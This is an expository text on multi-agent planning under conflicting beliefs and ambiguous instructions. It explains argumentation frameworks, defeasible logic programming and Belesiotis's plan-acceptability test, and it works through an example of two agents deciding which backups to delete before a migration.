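# Agreeing on a plan when agents hold conflicting beliefs or read their instructions differently

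## What the agents have to agree on, and how they can differ

Multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several programs can work out a course of action together. In this field, an agent is a program that holds beliefs, chooses actions and can exchange messages with others. Researchers have mostly studied which agents should plan, which should act, and how to keep one agent's actions from interfering with another's. Belesiotis (2012), in *Argumentation-Based Methods for Multi-Perspective Cooperative Planning*, pointed out that this work usually allows for agents with different abilities but not incompatible views of the world. Agents can easily come to hold such views when a sensor fails, a record goes out of date, or they draw different inferences. A cautious agent will then refuse a plan it believes is useless or harmful, however confident its partner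 is.

A person often sets the task in ordinary words, which two agents can interpret differently even if they have identical beliefs about the world.

### Plans, principals and specifications

*Actions, Planning and Defeasible Reasoning* (Simari, García and Capobianco) divides the simplest planning problem into three parts: descriptions of the starting world, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. In an example from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Pellier and Fiorino, 2004), a taxi can drive from downtown to the park only if it is downtown and has at least 10 units of fuel. Afterwards it is at the park with 10 units fewer. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a partial order that leaves the timing of some of them open. It solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when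 it is performed and the goal holds at the end.

Belesiotis writes the problem as P = ⟨F, I, O, G⟩, where F is the vocabulary for stating facts, I the starting state, O the set of action descriptions and G the goal. A state σ is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Performing an action a removes the facts that a makes false, eff⁻(a), and adds those that it makes true, eff⁺(a), so the next state is

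γ(a, σ) = (σ − eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a).

To check a plan, a planner starts from I and applies this function for each action in turn, testing the action's preconditions first. Classical planning, the standard version of the problem, assumes that the planner knows I and O completely and that the outcome of every action is certain.

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The specification is whatever tells the agents what to achieve and what to avoid. It can be an instruction, a goal formula, a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) or a set of rules. An instruction in English usually has more than one definite interpretation, and each of these is called a reading. A planner needs one reading before it can write down the goal G, and the notation does not record the wording that G came from.

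Agreement on a plan can mean two things. In *Finding Agreed Plans*, Wickler treats it as commitment, meaning that every action in the plan has an agent that intends to carry it out. Wickler's example has three cranes, each able to lift two of three types of container, and no crane has authority over another. An ordinary planner could easily find the moves, but getting each crane to take on its share is harder. Wickler assumes that all the agents agree on the starting state and the goals. Belesiotis largely takes commitment for granted and focuses on belief, meaning whether the agents can all accept that the plan is executable and reaches the goal. Agents with a common goal have little reason to hold back from a plan they all believe in, so the main obstacle to agreement is a difference in beliefs.

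### Three kinds of disagreement

Belesiotis gives each agent i its own version of the planning problem, Pᵢ = ⟨F, Iᵢ, Oᵢ, G⟩, where the parts with subscripts can differ between agents. Agents with different Iᵢ disagree about the starting facts, such as whether a door is locked or a file exists. Agents with different Oᵢ disagree about what actions do or what must be true before anyone can perform them. G has no subscript because Belesiotis assumes that agents share a goal, as well as a vocabulary for facts and actions. Two agents that read an instruction differently have different goals, Gᵢ, so they disagree about what the task is.

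Each kind of disagreement calls for different evidence. An agent can often settle a dispute about the starting facts by looking, and a dispute about what an action does by consulting a manual or trying the action somewhere harmless. But an agent can't learn what a principal meant by a word by inspecting the world state that a planner represents. Customs, documents and the principal's earlier requests may all be evidence of the meaning, but the principal's own answer has an authority that neither agent's observations have.

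Belesiotis summarises a scheme Atkinson published in 2005 that similarly separates facts from effects, and effects from goals. Someone who proposes an action claims that in circumstances R the agents should do A to realise goal G, which promotes some value V. An opponent can ask whether the circumstances are as stated, whether A is possible, whether it has the stated consequences, whether those consequences bring about G, and whether G serves V. Belesiotis's summary includes no question about whether G is what the principal wanted.

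Belesiotis illustrates the first two kinds of disagreement with two agents guiding a robot to an exit across a small grid. Both know where the robot and the exit are, and both believe that the middle-left square is on fire. One agent believes that the middle-right square has a locked door. The other knows nothing of the door, but it has a better model of the fire: it believes that a robot cannot safely cross a square with flammable objects in it when a neighbouring square is burning, and there are such objects on the direct route. (Belesiotis's text gives both beliefs to the same agent, but the plans make sense only if the agents hold one each.)

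The agent that knows about the door sends the robot straight past the fire (down, down, left, exit). Its partner rejects this as unsafe and proposes a detour (right, down, down, left, left, exit), which the first agent rejects because it runs through the locked door. The agents can reach a third plan by pooling their beliefs. The robot goes left, picks something up (evidently the key), goes right twice and down, unlocks the door, and then goes down and left to the exit. This plan takes ten steps, compared with four and six for the original plans. Neither agent would have found it alone, because the first saw no need to avoid the fire and the second didn't know there was a door to unlock.

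### Why the agents do not simply merge their beliefs

Putting everything the agents believe into one store and handing it to an ordinary planner works for the robot's escape because each agent mostly lacks something that the other knows. The method can fail when the agents contradict each other, as when one believes the door is locked and the other believes it is not. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, and some logic programming languages have the same defect. In *Defeasible Logic Programming*, García and Simari describe one, extended logic programming, in which a single contradictory pair makes every statement in the language derivable. A planner that used such a store could prove, for example, that the robot was already at the exit.

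Somebody would therefore have to remove beliefs until the rest were consistent. Belesiotis objects that this requires a central process, and that there is no general way to tell whose version should win. The answer can also depend on the circumstances, so a single edit of the store may not suit every plan. An edit made before planning also has to settle every conflict, including those that don't affect any plan the agents might consider. For example, the robot could still leave if the two agents disagreed about the colour of the door. *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation*, a 1995 paper on conversations between a consultant and a client who carries out the plan, similarly limits argument by relevance: an agent that keeps a disputed belief should try to justify it to its partner if the belief is relevant to the task at hand.

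Pardo, Pajares and colleagues (2011), in *Multiagent Argumentation for Cooperative Planning in DeLP-POP*, also raise concerns about efficiency and privacy. A central planner would have to know all the agents' beliefs and abilities, which is more than any one plan requires. Their own method is a discussion in which each agent adopts the facts, rules and actions it finds in the others' messages. The agents still reveal information, but only what comes up in the discussion.

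How much these problems matter depends on the case. If two programs belong to one company and hold only a few dozen beliefs, merging those beliefs takes little work and raises few privacy concerns. But a single contradiction among the beliefs would still make the merged set inconsistent.

### Defeasible reasoning

Agents with contradictory evidence need a way of reasoning that does not let them prove everything from it. Reasoning is defeasible when new information can overturn a conclusion without overturning any of its premises. García and Simari distinguish strict rules, such as "all penguins are birds", from defeasible rules, such as "birds usually fly". Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they drop that conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly.

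In this literature, an argument is a chain of facts and rules that supports a conclusion. One argument attacks another by disputing its conclusion, a premise or an inference, and a successful attack is called a defeat. Simari and colleagues give the example of an agent called Sam, who is lost in the dark and must decide whether to strike a match. Sam wants light, which is a reason to strike it, but also knows that the room is a gunpowder shed, which is a reason not to. Both arguments start from true facts, and Sam cannot decide until something settles which one prevails.

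García and Simari allow defeasible rules to contradict one another but require the facts and strict rules to be consistent. Disputed beliefs therefore have to be represented as defeasible. Belesiotis does this for planning by treating one agent's belief that the door is locked as a reason to think so, and another agent's contrary belief as a reason to think otherwise. A conclusion is warranted if its argument survives every attack that can be built from the available beliefs. A plan is acceptable if the agents' combined beliefs warrant the conclusions that the agents can execute it and that it reaches the goal.

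### The backup example

Dana, the principal, tells two agents, A and B, "Delete the old backups before Friday's migration." The migration will move the company's data to a new system and needs 300 GB of free disk space. Three backups fill the disk.

| Backup | Age | Size | "Old" to A | "Old" to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 months | 200 GB | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 months | 150 GB | yes | no |
| 3 | 2 weeks | 150 GB | no | no |

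A reads "old" as more than 30 days old. B reads it as past the retention date, the end of the one year for which the company keeps a backup. A company rule also forbids deleting the only complete copy of anything. A believes a tape copy of backup 1 exists, but B believes the tape is unreadable, which would make backup 1 the only complete copy.

A few further assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The disk starts with no free space, and deleting a backup frees its full size at once. Backups 2 and 3 have complete copies elsewhere, and neither agent doubts this. Both agents treat the 300 GB as part of the goal and believe Dana has not authorised them to delete any backup that is not old.

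In the planning notation, the delete action has two preconditions: the backup is on the disk, and another complete copy exists. The agents agree about the action, so O is the same for both. O would differ if B believed that the system kept deleted files for a week before releasing the space. The agents disagree about the starting facts, because of the tape, and about the task, because of the word "old". Each dispute has two possible outcomes, so there are four cases.

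| | Tape copy is readable | Tape copy is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| "Old" means over 30 days | Delete 1 and 2: 350 GB, enough | Delete only 2: 150 GB, which is 150 GB short |
| "Old" means past one year | Delete 1: 200 GB, which is 100 GB short | Delete nothing: 300 GB short |

A's beliefs put it in the top left cell, where it has a plan, while B is in the bottom right cell and has none. A's plan requires both that the tape is readable and that "old" means over 30 days, so persuading B of only one of these would not be enough. Backups 2 and 3 together take up exactly 300 GB, so a plan using just those two would avoid the tape, but backup 3 is not old on either reading.

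The agents could settle one dispute by loading the tape and trying to read it, but that would not show them what Dana meant. Wrongly deleting a backup is also worse than wrongly waiting, because an agent that waits can still delete it on Thursday, but nobody can restore backup 1 from an unreadable tape.

### From one planner to several

The study of defeasible reasoning began in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* traces it to Roderick Chisholm, starting in 1957, and to John Pollock, who later built OSCAR, an AI system that reasoned this way.

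Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998) applied the idea to planning. In goal regression, the planner works backwards from the goal. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, adopts that action's preconditions as new goals, and repeats until it reaches things that are already true. To light a fire one needs a match and tinder, so the planner makes a plan for getting each and joins the two plans. The joined plans may interfere with each other. Conventional planners rule out interference before they propose a plan, which assumes they can compute all of it. Pollock argued that an agent in a complex environment may be unable to do this, so it should propose the joint plan anyway and be ready to withdraw it if it finds interference. A companion report, *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, describes an experimental planner that works this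 way.

In Simari and colleagues' 2004 system, an agent may perform an action only if its preconditions are warranted by arguments about the state of the world. An ordinary planner protects a fact that a later step needs by barring earlier steps from deleting it. That protection is not enough when the later step depends on an argument, because an earlier step can ruin the plan by deleting a fact that the argument rests on or by adding a fact that makes a counter-argument possible.

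All of that work concerned a single planner. Pellier and Fiorino, also in 2004, had several agents build one plan through conjecture and refutation. When a precondition is missing, their planner records an assumption for a teammate to make true and continues. In their taxi dialogue, the first agent can drive a passenger to the park if it has fuel. The second offers fuel but objects that someone must pay for the taxi. The first has no money, so a third agent pays. Each time, a teammate supplies what is lacking, so the exchange removes obstacles to the plan and leaves no real dispute of fact.

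The system of Pardo and colleagues is closer to a debate, with agents taking turns to propose plans and argue against them. Each agent may start with different facts, rules and abilities, but the starting facts must be consistent when combined. A and B would break this requirement if they entered their beliefs about the tape as plain facts. Belesiotis dropped the requirement and let agents contradict one another about both the starting state and the actions. Pajares Ferrando and Onaindia later implemented the approach of Pardo and colleagues in *Defeasible Argumentation for Multi-Agent Planning in Ambient Intelligence Applications* and tested it on health-care and other applications.

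Pellier and Fiorino, Pardo and colleagues, and Belesiotis all give the team a single goal. Their methods can handle the disagreement about the tape, at least once the agents treat their beliefs as reasons rather than settled facts. None of them set out to resolve disagreements like the one over "old", and whether the same methods can do so is an open question.

### The order of the work

Each stage depends on the one before. The agents first state where they differ, as the tables do for A and B. Next they need a test for whether a plan survives the objections to it, because without one they could not recognise an acceptable plan when they search. After the search come rules for discussion, which let the agents test and search without giving all their beliefs to one agent. Discussion will not settle some disputes about facts, so the agents must then choose a plan while they still disagree.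 They deal with different readings of an instruction after that, because they can treat the readings partly as another kind of uncertainty, sometimes with a probability for each, and partly as something to argue about. They question the principal late because doing so takes up the principal's time, and until A and B have planned under each reading, they cannot tell whether Dana's answer would change what they do.

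## Judging whether a plan survives the objections to it

Agent A plans to delete backups 1 and 2. Agent B objects that the tape is unreadable, so deleting backup 1 would destroy the only complete copy. To settle this, the agents need a way to record both beliefs without treating either as certain, and a test that compares the reasons for the plan with the reasons against it. Suppose for now that both agents take "old" to mean more than 30 days old, so they disagree only about the tape.

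### Contradictory beliefs as evidence

Pooling what A and B believe gives a state that contains both Copy(1), "backup 1 has another complete copy", and its negation, ¬Copy(1). A classical planner could not use such a state, but Belesiotis's approach can, because a statement in a state means only that somebody has a reason to believe it. If the state contains neither Copy(1) nor ¬Copy(1), nobody has any evidence either way.

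A planner also has to work out what happens to conflicting evidence after an agent acts. Belesiotis uses the example of a switch that turns on a light if the building has power. The table shows the evidence before and after an agent presses the switch.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| power, ¬light | power, light |
| ¬light | ¬light |
| ¬power, ¬light | ¬power, ¬light |
| power, ¬power, ¬light | power, ¬power, light, ¬light |

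The rule behind the table is that a statement e belongs to the next state in either of two cases:

- The action has an effect that produces e, and the present state contains all the conditions of that effect.
- The present state already contains e, and every effect that would produce the opposite of e has a doubtful condition. A condition is doubtful if the state does not contain it, or if the state contains its negation.

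In the bottom row, the evidence of power is a reason to expect light, but the evidence against power makes that effect doubtful, so the evidence of darkness also carries over. Belesiotis proves that an action produces a contradiction from a consistent state only if its own effects conflict. An ambiguity late in a plan therefore comes from an earlier disagreement about the facts or about what the actions do.

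For the team as a whole, Belesiotis pools everything that any agent's version of the action predicts. A sequence of actions is a candidate plan if at least one agent's description makes each action possible in turn and the final state contains the goal. A's plan qualifies because the pooled state contains Copy(1), even though it also contains ¬Copy(1). Any plan that one agent believes will work is a candidate for the whole team.

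In *A Generative Dialogue System for Arguing about Plans in Situation Calculus*, Belesiotis, Rovatsos and Rahwan give an earlier and much stricter definition, under which a plan is acceptable only if it solves each agent's own planning problem. A's plan then fails until B stops believing the tape is unreadable, even if A has evidence that B is mistaken. Belesiotis's later definition falls between the two in strictness, because it requires the reasons for a plan to withstand the reasons against it, whichever agent supplies them.

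### Which arguments to accept

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out what has become the standard way to judge conflicting arguments. Dung disregards what the arguments say and records only which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. The tape dispute has three:

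- **a:** The log records a tape copy of backup 1, so the agents may delete backup 1.
- **b:** A verification error this morning shows that the copy is unreadable.
- **c:** The error concerned another tape.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. A set S defends an argument x if, for every attacker of x, some member of S attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. Dung then defines a function that takes a set S and returns everything S defends:

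F(S) = {x ∈ AR : S defends x}.

The grounded extension is the smallest set that F returns unchanged. In a finite framework, a program can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears:

- F(∅) = {c}, because nothing attacks c.
- F({c}) = {a, c}, because c attacks b, which is the only attacker of a.
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the calculation stops.

The agents accept c and then a, and may delete backup 1. If nobody has evidence for c, the calculation starts with b instead. F(∅) = {b} and F({b}) = {b}, so the agents reject a and keep the backup.

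If there is no c, and the log and the error report are equally good evidence about the tape, then a and b attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. The agents have shown neither that the copy is readable nor that it is unreadable. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains. There are two here, {a} and {b}, and each is a consistent position that a reasonable agent could hold. Every framework has at least one preferred extension and exactly one grounded extension.

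Bringing c back breaks the deadlock, since c has no attacker and defends a. Dung's opening example has the same structure. Two people from countries at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government refuses to recognise the first's, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nobody answers, so the first speaker wins, as in the saying Dung quotes, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The accusation could be false, but under Dung's method agents decide what to accept given the arguments they have. In the tape dispute, c would break the deadlock even if it were wrong, as long as nobody could answer it.

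A credulous agent accepts an argument that appears in at least one preferred extension, while a sceptical agent requires it to appear in all of them. A credulous agent could accept a in the deadlock and delete the backup. The grounded extension is stricter than the sceptical standard. For example, A may have a record that the tape is in the vault, while B has an equally good record that it is at a branch office. The only objection to relying on the copy is that the tape is lost, and either record is a reason to reject that objection. Both preferred extensions therefore include relying on the copy. The grounded extension is empty, because the records conflict and nothing favours either one. Under the grounded extension, the agents would turn down a deletion that both think is safe because they disagree about where the tape is.

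Belesiotis uses the grounded extension for simplicity and notes that other standards would fit the same framework. The grounded extension is a sensible standard for deciding whether to delete backups, where a mistake is permanent and there is time to check. A team with only minutes to act might reasonably prefer a looser standard.

### Building the arguments

Dung does not specify what an argument is made of or how a program finds the attacks. Belesiotis takes both from defeasible logic programming (DeLP), García and Simari's system. Its defeasible rules take the form "conclusion ⇐ conditions", so Copy(1) ⇐ Logged(1) means that a log entry is a reason to believe there is a copy.

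A derivation is a sequence of statements, each of which is either a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions appear earlier. Objections don't block a derivation, so a program may derive both Copy(1) from the log and ¬Copy(1) from the error report. An argument for a conclusion is a set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, derives the conclusion without leading to a contradiction. No smaller part of the set may be enough to derive the conclusion.

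One argument can attack another at its final conclusion or at a step along the way. Argument b contradicts Copy(1), a step in argument a, rather than directly contradicting a's conclusion, "the agents may delete backup 1". The program therefore compares b only with the part of a that leads to Copy(1), since the strength of the rest is irrelevant to whether the copy exists. If b is stronger than that part, García and Simari call it a proper defeater. If neither is stronger, b is a blocking defeater. If b is weaker, its attack fails.

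To test a conclusion, the program builds a dialectical tree with the supporting argument at the root, the defeaters of that argument below it, their own defeaters below them, and so on. It then works upwards from the ends of the branches. An argument with nothing below it is undefeated, and any other argument is defeated if at least one of the arguments directly below it is undefeated. The conclusion is warranted if the root is undefeated. The tape dispute gives a single branch in which c is undefeated, b is defeated and a is undefeated. The program can often skip part of a larger tree, because a single undefeated argument defeats the argument above it. Given a statement, the program returns "yes" if the statement is warranted, "no" if its negation is warranted, "undecided" if neither is, and "unknown" if the statement is not in its vocabulary.

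García and Simari restrict the branches to prevent circular or inconsistent debates. A branch must be finite, the arguments on each side must be consistent with one another, and no argument may repeat an earlier argument in the branch or part of one. Only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater. García and Simari illustrate this last rule with Hobbes, a tiger that is both a baby and a pet. Being a tiger is a reason to think Hobbes is dangerous, while being a baby and being a pet are each reasons to think he is not. If all three reasons are equally strong, the pet argument should not defeat the tiger argument and so reinstate the baby argument, because two reasons would then beat one simply by outnumbering it.

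Oddly, the restriction can let the plan in the tape dispute survive a stronger objection but lose to a weaker one. Suppose c is as strong as the part of b that it attacks, the belief that this morning's error concerned the tape with backup 1. If b is stronger than a, then b is a proper defeater, so the restriction does not apply, c may answer b, and a survives. If b is only as strong as a, then b is a blocking defeater, c is not strong enough to answer it, and a loses. García and Simari accept a result of the first kind in one of their examples, while noting that several other systems would leave the matter undecided. Belesiotis avoids the anomaly by building arguments as in DeLP but judging them by Dung's grounded extension, which leaves a out in both cases.

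### Claims about the future and the definition of an acceptable plan

A plan depends on claims about states that do not exist yet. Belesiotis writes these in defeasible situation calculus, a combination of DeLP and the situation calculus, the logical language that John McCarthy introduced in 1963 for reasoning about change. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the start, and do(x, s) is the situation that follows when an agent performs action x in situation s. Poss(x, s) means that x is possible in s. All the rules are defeasible, including those for the agents' starting beliefs, so no belief is beyond challenge. Some of the rules for the backups are:

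| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Copy(1, S₀) ⇐ Logged(1, S₀) | A log entry is a reason to believe that backup 1 has a copy. |
| ¬Copy(1, S₀) ⇐ Error(1, S₀) | An error on its tape is a reason to believe that it has none. |
| Poss(delete(1), s) ⇐ OnDisk(1, s), Copy(1, s) | The agents can delete backup 1 if it is on the disk and has a copy. |
| ¬OnDisk(1, do(x, s)) ⇐ x = delete(1) | Deleting backup 1 removes it from the disk. |
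| OnDisk(2, do(x, s)) ⇐ OnDisk(2, s), x ≠ delete(2) | Backup 2 stays on the disk until somebody deletes it. |

The bottom rule specifies what an action leaves unchanged. Agents can disagree about this as well as about what an action changes, and each disagreement produces arguments. Some rules also contain the word "not", which marks an assumption. In the light-switch example, an agent may conclude that pressing the switch leaves the light off if the light was off before and *not* power holds, meaning that no argument for power has survived. An argument for power defeats any argument that relies on this assumption, regardless of either argument's strength.

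Judging a plan by rules instead of state by state can change the verdict when the agents know nothing about some fact. In another of Belesiotis's examples, a lamp lights if it is plugged in, and an agent can plug it in only if the cable is not cut. The agents have conflicting evidence about the cable and none about whether the lamp is already plugged in. In the state-by-state calculation, all the evidence after plugging in the lamp and switching it on supports the conclusion that it is lit. But if the evidence for a cut cable is stronger, the rules warrant the conclusion that the lamp is still dark. Belesiotis removes the mismatch by adding both "plugged in" and "not plugged in" to the starting state as the weakest possible evidence, and doing the same for every other fact on which the agents have no view.

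With these pieces in place, Belesiotis defines when agents should accept a plan. Let the plan consist of the actions x₁, …, xₙ, let Sₖ be the situation after the first k actions, and let the goal consist of the statements G₁, …, Gₘ. The plan is acceptable if and only if the agents' combined beliefs warrant all of the following:

Poss(x₁, S₀), Poss(x₂, S₁), …, Poss(xₙ, Sₙ₋₁), G₁(Sₙ), …, Gₘ(Sₙ).

A statement is warranted here if the grounded extension of all the arguments the agents' beliefs can produce contains an argument for it. A's plan needs three statements to be warranted: that the agents can delete backup 1 at the start, that they can then delete backup 2, and that the disk has 300 GB free at the end. Nobody disputes the second, and the third only requires adding 200 and 150. The plan therefore depends on argument a, so the plan is acceptable when c is available and fails when b goes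 unanswered.

Belesiotis proves two properties of this test. The agents can never warrant both a statement and its negation, because the grounded extension is conflict-free. Adding steps to a plan also does not change the verdict on its earlier steps, because arguments about later situations cannot attack claims about earlier ones. A planner that searches for acceptable plans can therefore keep its results for the earlier steps when it extends a plan.

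### Finding further objections

Belesiotis's definition covers only the objections that somebody cannot perform an action or that the plan misses the goal. A plan may also be rejected because it is wasteful, has a bad side effect, or depends on someone who will not cooperate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, look for such objections with an argument scheme, which is a standard pattern of argument with a list of critical questions, each about one place where an argument of that pattern can fail. They use Atkinson's 2005 scheme, which justifies an action by its goal and the value behind that goal, and divide the seventeen questions among three stages of reasoning.

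| Stage | Number of questions | An example for the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation: what is relevant and what could happen | 8 | Does deleting a file free its space at once? |
| Epistemic reasoning: what the situation is | 2 | Is the tape readable? |
| Action selection: what to do | 7 | Could the agents move backup 2 to another disk instead? |

To make the questions precise, Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent possible states of the world as points and the agents' joint actions as arrows between them. The function τ(q, j) gives the state that results when the agents perform joint action j in state q. Another function, δ, labels each move from one state to the next as promoting a value (+), demoting it (−) or leaving it unchanged (=). Under the scheme, an agent should take part in j because τ(q, j) is a state q′ in which a desired statement has become true, and because δ(q, q′,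 v) is + for one of the agent's values v. The question "Does the action have the stated consequences?" becomes a check on whether τ(q, j) is q′. A program can go through the list of questions and raise an objection for each check that fails.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to add the seventeenth question, whether the other agents are certain to do their part, when they moved from one agent's actions to joint ones. They needed it because the same choice by one agent can lead to different states depending on what the rest do. Belesiotis's definition omits this check and most of the action-selection questions, so a plan can be acceptable under it and still be worse than an obvious alternative. None of the seventeen questions covers whether the goal is what the principal meant.

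The scheme was designed for one action at a time. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that it covers only the next state, and they add arguments about later consequences. In *Arguments over Co-operative Plans*, Medellin-Gasque, Atkinson and colleagues write a scheme for whole plans that several agents carry out together. Their 66 critical questions fall into six layers, which run from the conditions of a single action, through its timing and the way actions combine, to alternatives outside the plan. One question is whether the actions can be reordered. In A's plan they can, and although Belesiotis's test gives the same result for both orders, deleting backup 2 first, which nobody objects to, lets the agents load the tape and try to read it before anyone touches backup 1.

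Medellin-Gasque and colleagues suggest that a question can count as a weak form of attack. Dung's framework has no weak attacks, so a designer has to decide what happens if B asks whether the tape is readable without offering evidence. In Belesiotis's system the question has no effect, because an objection must be an argument supported by beliefs. That seems right as a general policy, since otherwise an agent could block any plan by asking 66 questions. The lists are more useful for finding possible objections, if only those that an agent can support are added to the graph. The rules of the discussion determine who must answer a question and when.

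### What decides between conflicting arguments

In Belesiotis's system, contradiction is mutual, so if b contradicts the step Copy(1), the argument for that step also contradicts b. The one-way attacks in the first version of the tape dispute therefore depend on the assumptions that b is better evidence about the copy than the log is, and that c is better evidence about which tape failed than the belief it attacks. The agents need some basis for these assumptions.

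García and Simari's main criterion is specificity, which favours the argument that uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. Their example is a frightened chicken called Tina. Birds usually fly, chickens usually do not, and frightened chickens usually do. An argument from "chicken" beats one from "bird" because the second needs the extra step that chickens are birds. An argument from "frightened chicken" beats one from "chicken" because it uses more information. The program therefore concludes that Tina flies without anyone having to rank the rules by hand.

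Specificity does not settle the tape dispute, because the log and the error report are separate evidence and neither includes the other. But suppose the programmer had written the second rule as "a tape that is in the log and has since failed verification is unreadable". Its conditions would then include those of the first rule, and b would win even though the evidence was the same. Under specificity, a small difference in wording can therefore decide which agent is judged right.

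Belesiotis prefers to rank beliefs by how credible they are. Each belief gets a number, and an argument is as strong as the weakest belief it relies on:

pref(argument) = the lowest pref of any belief in it.

The number can reflect how authoritative the source is, how recent the observation is, or how often the belief has led to failed plans. An agent's beliefs about an action may also count for more if that agent performs it. Suppose the log entry in argument a scores 2. Argument b relies on this morning's error report, which scores 3 because it is recent, and on the belief that the failed tape is the one with backup 1. The general rules all score at least 3, and nobody has evidence for c.

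| Score for "the failed tape is the one with backup 1" | Strength of b | Outcome | May the agents delete backup 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a defeats b | yes |
| 2 | 2 | a and b defeat each other | no |
| 3 | 3 | b defeats a | no |

Preferences can also be between an agent's values. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) describes a robot choosing a route to a pharmacy. One route cuts through a neighbour's garden, which violates the neighbour's privacy. Another respects privacy but involves crossing the road away from the pedestrian crossing, which is unsafe. The third is private and safe but takes the robot through water, which is bad for its condition. Arguments for different routes attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same route, but an attack fails if the value behind it ranks below the value behind its target. The robot ranks safety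 first, its own condition second and privacy third, so nothing defeats the safety argument for the wet route, and the robot takes that route. If it ranked its condition above safety, the same arguments would leave it with no route. The risk of water damage would defeat every argument for the wet route, the road would still be unsafe, and the garden route would have nothing in its favour.

It is fair to object that the preferences largely determine the outcome. In the table, one number determines whether the agents delete what may be the only complete copy, and A and B can disagree about that number as easily as about the tape. García and Simari call the comparison of arguments "a central problem in defeasible argumentation". Belesiotis assumes that the agents agree on how to calculate preferences and that, because they are cooperating, each accepts the values its partners report. But a cooperative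 agent can still overrate its own sensors, and would then win arguments that it should lose.

One reply is that the agents can manage without preferences by treating every direct contradiction as a tie. Under the grounded extension, a tie leads to rejection unless an argument like c breaks it, so A and B would keep backup 1. That is only as safe as doing nothing, which here leaves Friday's migration without enough space.

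Some objections also succeed without any ranking. The programmer could add the condition *not* another tape to the rule behind b, so that an error is a reason to think the copy unreadable as long as no argument has survived for the error being on a different tape. Argument c would then defeat b whatever their scores, because it attacks an assumption that b relies on. The result would depend on whoever writes the rules, who has to choose what an agent may assume until someone shows otherwise.

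The most direct reply is to let the agents argue about the preferences too. García and Simari point out that Prakken and Sartor's 1997 system allows defeasible reasoning about the priorities among rules. B could argue that a recent report outranks an old log entry, and A could answer that this scanner often names the wrong tape. These arguments may conflict too, and the process ends only when the agents reach a shared standard or another tie. Still, it shows the agents what they actually disagree about, and the scanner's past record might settle that. None of these replies makes preferences unnecessary. Where the evidence conflicts directly, "acceptable" means acceptable under a particular ranking, so the agents should record the ranking with the verdict.

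### When there is no evidence either way

Sometimes agents have no evidence at all, unlike in a tie, where they have evidence on both sides. Without a log entry or an error report, nobody can argue that backup 1 has a copy, so nobody can show that the agents may delete it. The plan is then not acceptable, even though no one has an objection to it.

For domains with this much uncertainty, Belesiotis defines a weaker standard, the partially warranted plan. The agents must still warrant the goal, but they no longer have to show that each action is possible, only that no argument that it is impossible survives. Every acceptable plan is also partially warranted, but not vice versa. If the agents find several partially warranted plans, Belesiotis suggests ranking them by how many of their conditions lack evidence.

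The weaker standard works only if the agents have rules about when an action is impossible. If they had a rule that a backup cannot be deleted unless another copy exists, they would reject A's plan when b went unanswered. Strictly applied, the definition would also reject the plan if a and b were tied, because nothing would have defeated the argument against deletion. But if the agents had no evidence about the tape, the plan would pass, and they might delete the only complete copy because nobody had checked the tape.

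Belesiotis's notation also lets whoever writes a rule treat its conditions differently, requiring positive evidence for some and using "not" to assume that others hold until evidence against them appears. Belesiotis recommends "not" for conditions that rarely fail, such as the electricity supply in a building. For the delete action, the agents could reasonably assume that the disk is working. They should need positive evidence that another copy exists, because the company forbids deleting the only copy and the agents could not undo the mistake.

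## Searching for a plan that all the agents can accept

A and B can now test a plan, but they still have to find one that passes, and they can't try every plan. The smallest Rovers problem in Belesiotis's tests has 900 possible actions, which makes 810,000 two-step plans and 729 million three-step plans, and each might need its own argument.

Researchers have combined planning with argument in two ways. In the first, an ordinary planner produces a complete plan, which the agents test and send back if necessary. In the second, the agents argue about each step as they add it. Testing complete plans lets the agents use fast existing software, but Belesiotis's planners of this kind can miss an acceptable plan. Proofs show that agents who argue step by step will find a plan if one exists, but these proofs require the agents to agree on more at the start.

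### Testing complete plans

An ordinary planner usually stores only the facts that are true and treats everything else as false, so it can't hold both Copy(1) and ¬Copy(1). Belesiotis avoids this problem by replacing each negative statement with a new positive one, so ¬Copy(1) becomes, say, NoCopy(1). The planner can store both Copy(1) and NoCopy(1) because it doesn't treat them as opposites.

The translation also merges the agents' descriptions of each action. Suppose one agent believes that an action requires p and produces e when c holds, while another believes that it requires p′ and produces e when c′ holds. The merged action has these parts:

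- **Precondition:** p ∨ p′, so the action is possible if either agent thinks it is.
- **Effects:** e if p ∧ c holds, and e if p′ ∧ c′ holds.
- **Removal:** the opposite of e disappears only if both descriptions predict e.

Any plan that solves the translated problem is a candidate plan, which the agents then have to test.

Belesiotis's iterative-revision planner runs in a loop:

1. It sends the translated problem to an ordinary planner.
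2. It tests the plan that comes back against all the arguments the agents' beliefs can produce.
3. If the plan is acceptable, it returns the plan and stops.
4. If not, it changes the problem so that the next plan cannot rely on the statements that failed, and starts again. It gives up when the ordinary planner finds nothing new.

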